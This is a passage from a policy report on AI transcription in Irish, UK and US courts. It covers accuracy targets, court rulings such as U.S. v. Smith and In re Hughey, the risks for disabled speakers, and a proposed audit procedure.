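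Only judges and Courts Service staff will use the assistant, after training, and the service tells them not to rely on its text without checking the audio. The service doesn't intend the assistant to replace outside transcription companies. As an example of its use, a spokesman described finding one exchange in a five-hour sitting. At lecture speed, that sitting would contain about 45,000 words and, at a 2.2% error rate, nearly 1,000 errors. Most of those errors are acceptable in a search tool, because the user listens to the passage once the assistant has found it.

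If the software garbles the evidence of a witness with aphasia, a search of the transcript for the witness's words may find nothing, and a judge could conclude that the witness never said them. The instruction to check the audio does not help in this case, because nobody would know which part of the recording to replay.

The service does reject tools that perform badly. In the Irish Examiner's *'A powerful tool'*, it said that it had not deployed a staff chatbot or a tool for anonymising judgments, and that a June 2026 assessment had found an AI assistant for judges unfit for purpose. The newspaper's *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* (2026) reported in July that the audio assistant had passed its initial tests and that the service planned a controlled deployment for September and October.

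### Crown Court transcripts

Private contractors produce Crown Court transcripts in England and Wales, and victims have paid hundreds or even thousands of pounds for them. In April 2026 the UK government announced a study, led by HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), of whether Justice Transcribe, the Ministry of Justice's own AI tool, could meet the required accuracy more quickly and cheaply. The announcement, *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims* (2026), does not specify the number of hearings, the mix of speakers or the scoring method, and it reports no results.

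In May 2025 the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, told Parliament that contractors must produce transcripts that are 99.5% accurate and that the ministry was aiming for a similar level from AI (*Law Reporting*, 2025). At that standard, a 30,000-word transcript could have at most 150 errors. The Irish software made 585, nearly four times as many, though the two countries may count errors differently. The contractors may also fall short of the 99.5% their contract requires. HMCTS could check by having the contractors and the AI transcribe the same recordings.

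A transcript can meet a 99.5% accuracy target and still record a disabled witness's evidence poorly. The target allows 150 errors in 30,000 words. If a witness with a severe stutter spoke 1,500 of those words, all 150 errors could fall in that witness's evidence, leaving one word in ten wrong.

Katie Wheatley, a partner at the law firm Bindmans, told New Law Journal that the study should explore how to verify and guarantee the accuracy of AI transcripts, and how to protect sensitive recordings, such as those of closed proceedings.

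### Judges' notes in immigration appeals

HMCTS uses AI transcription in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, which hears appeals against decisions on asylum and visas. The software gives judges a transcript and structured notes so that they don't have to write while listening. HMCTS finished testing at the start of 2025. Sackman (2026), in *Criminal Proceedings*, said the work showed "strong accuracy" but gave no figures. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* reports that the chamber now uses the tool nationally. The ministry has not finished the tool's entry in the public register of government algorithms.

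On its page *Justice Transcribe in Courts*, the ministry's Justice AI Unit mostly describes savings of effort: less note-taking, faster documents and more time for judges to engage with the parties. Having the attention of a judge who isn't writing could well help an appellant who stutters or speaks slowly. But asylum decisions can depend on whether a person gives the same dates and places each time, and a judge who reads a wrong date in the notes weeks later might take it for an inconsistency in the person's account.

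Sackman told Parliament that any expansion to other courts would need a process for finding, challenging and correcting errors. In another answer in *Criminal Proceedings* (2026), she said HMCTS would also have to define the evidential status of AI transcripts, meaning how far an appeal court could rely on them, and ensure that people review them. According to her answer in *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2026), the department had not published an estimate of the time saved by transcribing hearings as of March 2026. It expanded the tool across a whole tribunal without publishing that estimate or an accuracy figure.

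The Ministry of Justice's *Using AI to analyse foreign language audio* (2026) covers work on transcribing and translating foreign-language recordings. It concludes that tools with good benchmark results don't always do as well on operational data, so testing on real examples is essential. For an immigration tribunal, real examples would include second-language speakers, evidence through an interpreter, and appellants whose speech an injury or illness has changed.

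The ministry also uses AI to write up interviews outside the courtroom. Justice Transcribe summarised more than 1.5 million probation meetings between October 2025 and September 2026, and courts are now piloting a similar tool for pre-sentence reports, which judges read before sentencing. The pilot tool drafts notes from the recorded interview, and a probation practitioner corrects them. If a defendant has aphasia, the interview may contain long silences and half-finished sentences, which the draft could turn into a fluent account. The practitioner therefore needs to replay those passages as well as read the draft.

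### Barristers who record the evidence

In September 2026 Judge Nicholas Rimmer allowed all six barristers in a trial at Southwark Crown Court to record the proceedings for their own notes. Rose (2026), in *Judge allows counsel to record and transcribe proceedings*, reports that he called the decision "something of a leap into uncharted territory". The barristers wanted to concentrate on the live evidence, some of it about technical exhibits, and still have an accurate note. Rimmer said the court was allowing the recordings only because it couldn't reliably supply daily transcripts.

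The barristers must transcribe on the device or through one approved service, Plaud.ai. They may not share the recordings, store them in the cloud or let anyone use them to train language models, and must delete them as soon as practicable after the trial.

These notes are not the official record, so an error mostly harms the barrister who relies on it. The barristers get roughly what universities give students with a note-taking accommodation. A litigant who has no lawyer and cannot write and listen at the same time needs such notes at least as much, and a court could use Rimmer's conditions as a model for allowing them.

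### Social workers' records in family cases

UK social workers increasingly use AI to transcribe and summarise meetings with families, and courts use their records as evidence when deciding whether to take a child into care. In September 2026 Ellen Lefley, deputy legal director of the charity JUSTICE, warned that these tools threatened the integrity of that evidence. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports two main concerns.

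Lefley's first concern is that AI tools may invent text, which is more likely when a tool uses a language model to fill gaps left by poor audio or long silences. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found a summary that wrongly stated that a person had expressed suicidal thoughts.

Some tools delete the audio within 30 days by default. If a parent then denies having said something, the court has no recording to settle the dispute, and a parent who did say it can blame the software. Police and prosecutors already stress in their joint procedure that they should keep the original audio when they use AI to transcribe it.

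Parents with disabilities probably face more of this risk than others. A parent who stutters or has aphasia produces the long silences that Lefley describes, and a parent with a learning disability may find it harder to notice an error in a long report and object in time. The Ada Lovelace example doesn't show how often such inventions occur. But a rare invention can decide a care case if nobody can disprove it, so the recording is the most important safeguard here. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, regulators and families to agree on how long to keep it, allowing for privacy and the cost of storage.

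### A question that became a statement

The Michigan federal case *U.S. v. Smith* shows how much one wrong word can matter. Prosecutors gave the defence and the court an AI transcript of Smith's post-arrest interview with officers. In the transcript, Smith says, "But I need to have an attorney here." Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and heard a question: "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

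The officers had continued the interview without a lawyer. As Patrice (2026) explains in *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel*, US law protects a suspect who asks for a lawyer only if the request is unambiguous. The transcription error helped Smith because saying he needed a lawyer is much closer to requesting one than asking a question is. Berg corrected the error in a footnote and noted that no court reporter had reviewed the transcript, which the parties had only to help them follow the audio.

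Like the lost "not" in the acid warning, this single wrong word would barely change the error rate of an hour's transcript.

The same mistake could just as easily remove a request from the transcript. Dysarthria can flatten the pitch changes that distinguish a question from a statement, and an unclear first word may remove the other clue. The court got Smith's words right because a judge replayed the tape, and judges have the most reason to do that when the lawyers already dispute the wording. If a witness's evidence reads smoothly and nobody disputes it, the judge and lawyers may never replay the recording.

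Police audio is also often hard to hear. Lauren Harrington told the UK Parliament in *Written evidence (POL0002)* that experts who transcribe poor forensic recordings follow careful procedures, partly to avoid hearing what they expect to hear. No regulation covers those experts, and she believes that the non-experts who make such transcripts have even less guidance.

### The Texas and California rulings

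On December 4, 2026, the Texas Supreme Court made it easier for lawyers to use AI transcripts of depositions, which are sworn testimony taken before trial. Patrick Hughey had sued a construction company, Reddico, for wrongful termination. His side recorded a deposition on video through Skribe, a company that transcribes such videos using speech-to-text software and the help of a person who is not a certified reporter.

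The trial court struck the transcript, and the Court of Appeals, Ninth District of Texas, declined to intervene (*In Re Patrick Hughey v. the State of Texas*, 2025). The appeals court pointed out that Hughey could still play the video to the jury and had two months to hire a certified reporter to transcribe it.

The Supreme Court of Texas reversed that result in *In re Patrick Hughey* (2026). Chief Justice Blacklock wrote that when nobody takes a deposition down in shorthand, lawyers may produce the transcript from the recording by any reliable method. A judge can still order a certified reporter to transcribe the testimony again for good cause, but the objecting party has to show that the method or the transcript is unreliable. Using software isn't good cause by itself. A lawyer who knowingly or recklessly uses a materially wrong transcript risks severe sanctions.

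The Texas Supreme Court expressly did not decide whether Skribe's transcripts are accurate. The ABA Journal's *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition transcripts* (2026) fairly describes the ruling as opening the door to more AI, but the ruling is not evidence that the software works for a given witness.

The burden of proof is a problem for a disabled witness, who may not be a party to the case and so may have no lawyer to object. A lawyer on either side may also accept an error that helps their client if it seems too small to attract sanctions.

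Someone objecting to an AI transcript would do best to measure the error rate on the witness's words alone. In a hypothetical deposition of 20,000 words, the lawyers speak 14,000 and the software gets 2% of them wrong. A witness with dysarthria speaks the other 6,000, and the software gets 30% wrong. The overall error rate is 10.4%, which a lawyer might defend as tolerable, even though nearly a third of the witness's words are wrong. The objector can prove this from the video of the deposition, which also shows gestures, typed answers and pauses that no transcript contains.

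On August 10, 2026, California's Supreme Court held that courts must allow electronic recording of a hearing when no certified reporter is available, as CalMatters reports in *No court reporter?* (2026). State law had forbidden such recording in most cases. The ruling is about recording, not AI, but it will create many more hours of audio that courts and lawyers could transcribe with AI.

For a speaker whom transcribers often get wrong, a recording is better than no record, and it has the advantage over shorthand notes that anyone can replay it. But court reporters in California have a duty to stop people who talk over one another, and recording equipment can't do that or ask a witness to repeat an answer. A court that records without a reporter should have a clerk listen through the same microphones and interrupt when the speech is unclear.

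### The bill to study AI in US courts

The U.S. Senate's *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would create a 15-member task force to study speech-to-text technology in state and federal courts. Among other questions, the task force would have to report on whether the technology alters comments by anyone with "a speech impediment, unique speech pattern, accent, or dialect". It would also consider whether AI transcripts should carry a label and a log of the software version and the changes it made. Such a log would let an evaluator trace an error to a particular update.

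The House and Senate judiciary committees were considering the bill when FedScoop published *US courts would study AI speech-to-text under bipartisan, bicameral bill*. The Attorney General would have 60 days after enactment to set up the task force, which would then have 18 months to report. Even if Congress passed the bill now, courts might not get the report until the second half of 2028.

The court reporters' association, NCRA, whose members would lose work to the software, supports the bill. Its president, Cindy Isaacsen, told FedScoop that the aim was to "pump the brakes", and that the profession would be open to AI if it proved better than reporters. She said an automated system being tested at her local courthouse in Kansas had already suffered outages, and that a witness might have to describe a distressing event again if the equipment missed it.

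The bill would bar anyone who works for or receives money from an AI company from the 11 task force seats for people outside the federal government. It has no matching rule for people who earn their living from court reporting, and it reserves a seat for a member of a professional association concerned with the record, which an NCRA member could fill. It reserves none for a disabled person or a disability organisation. NCRA's interest in the outcome doesn't make its concerns wrong, but the task force could reach a biased conclusion if it tests only AI transcription. Jones's Philadelphia experiment found that court reporters also make serious errors on African American English, so the study should test reporters and AI systems on the same testimony.

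The bill's questions are about the court record and don't cover whether automatic captions would let a deaf juror or defendant follow a trial. The National Center for State Courts, which advises state courts in the US, has also studied the benefits and risks of AI transcription. The Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (2026) describes the technology as a promising way to make transcripts more available and improve accessibility. Cheaper transcripts help people read what was said at a hearing afterwards, but a deaf party needs to follow a witness's testimony while the witness is still on the stand.

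### What an adequate court audit would add

A Cambridge academic's review found that the justice system measures its AI by operational efficiency, not by whether it helps people with their legal problems (reported in Jones, 2026, *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*). A six-step audit of a written record could measure the record's effect on disabled speakers.

1. Draw hearings at random and score every speaker separately. Random hearings will contain few people with atypical speech, so add recordings of volunteers who stutter or have dysarthria, aphasia or deaf speech. They could answer questions in a mock cross-examination, in a real courtroom with its usual microphones.
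2. Give the same audio to the company or reporter that makes the transcripts now, and score both services against one reference transcript.
3. Have lawyers who don't know which service produced the text mark the errors that could change a finding. They should look for lost negations, questions that became statements, wrong dates and amounts, remarks credited to the wrong person, and invented sentences.
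4. Test the human review. Plant known errors in some transcripts, including plausible ones in the evidence of disabled speakers, and count how many the reviewers correct.
5. Test searching as well, if staff will search the text. Pick statements from the reference, half of them by speakers with atypical speech, and have staff try to find each one.
6. Check that a witness can hear the recording, challenge the text and get it corrected, and that the court keeps the audio at least until the time for appeals has run out.

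The fourth step matters because the Irish and British courts both depend on reviewers. To reduce the Irish software's 585 errors to the 150 that the British contract would allow, reviewers would have to correct 435, or 74%, without introducing new ones. They might easily correct obvious nonsense, but have more trouble with the fluent false sentences that software tends to produce from atypical speech.

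Live captions need a separate test. The court could film a mock trial and have deaf volunteers watch it once, as jurors would, some with a CART captioner and some with automatic captions. Hearing volunteers would watch the same film for comparison. All the volunteers would answer questions about the evidence, and the groups would then deliberate in a real jury room, where people interrupt each other and sit far from any microphone.

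A deaf defendant must also be able to read a witness's false answer, recognise that it is false and alert the lawyer in time to question the witness about it. The test should measure how long this takes with each service. The evaluator should also find out where each service sends the audio. Judge Rimmer would not let six barristers keep their recordings in the cloud, and a jury's private deliberations need at least as much protection.
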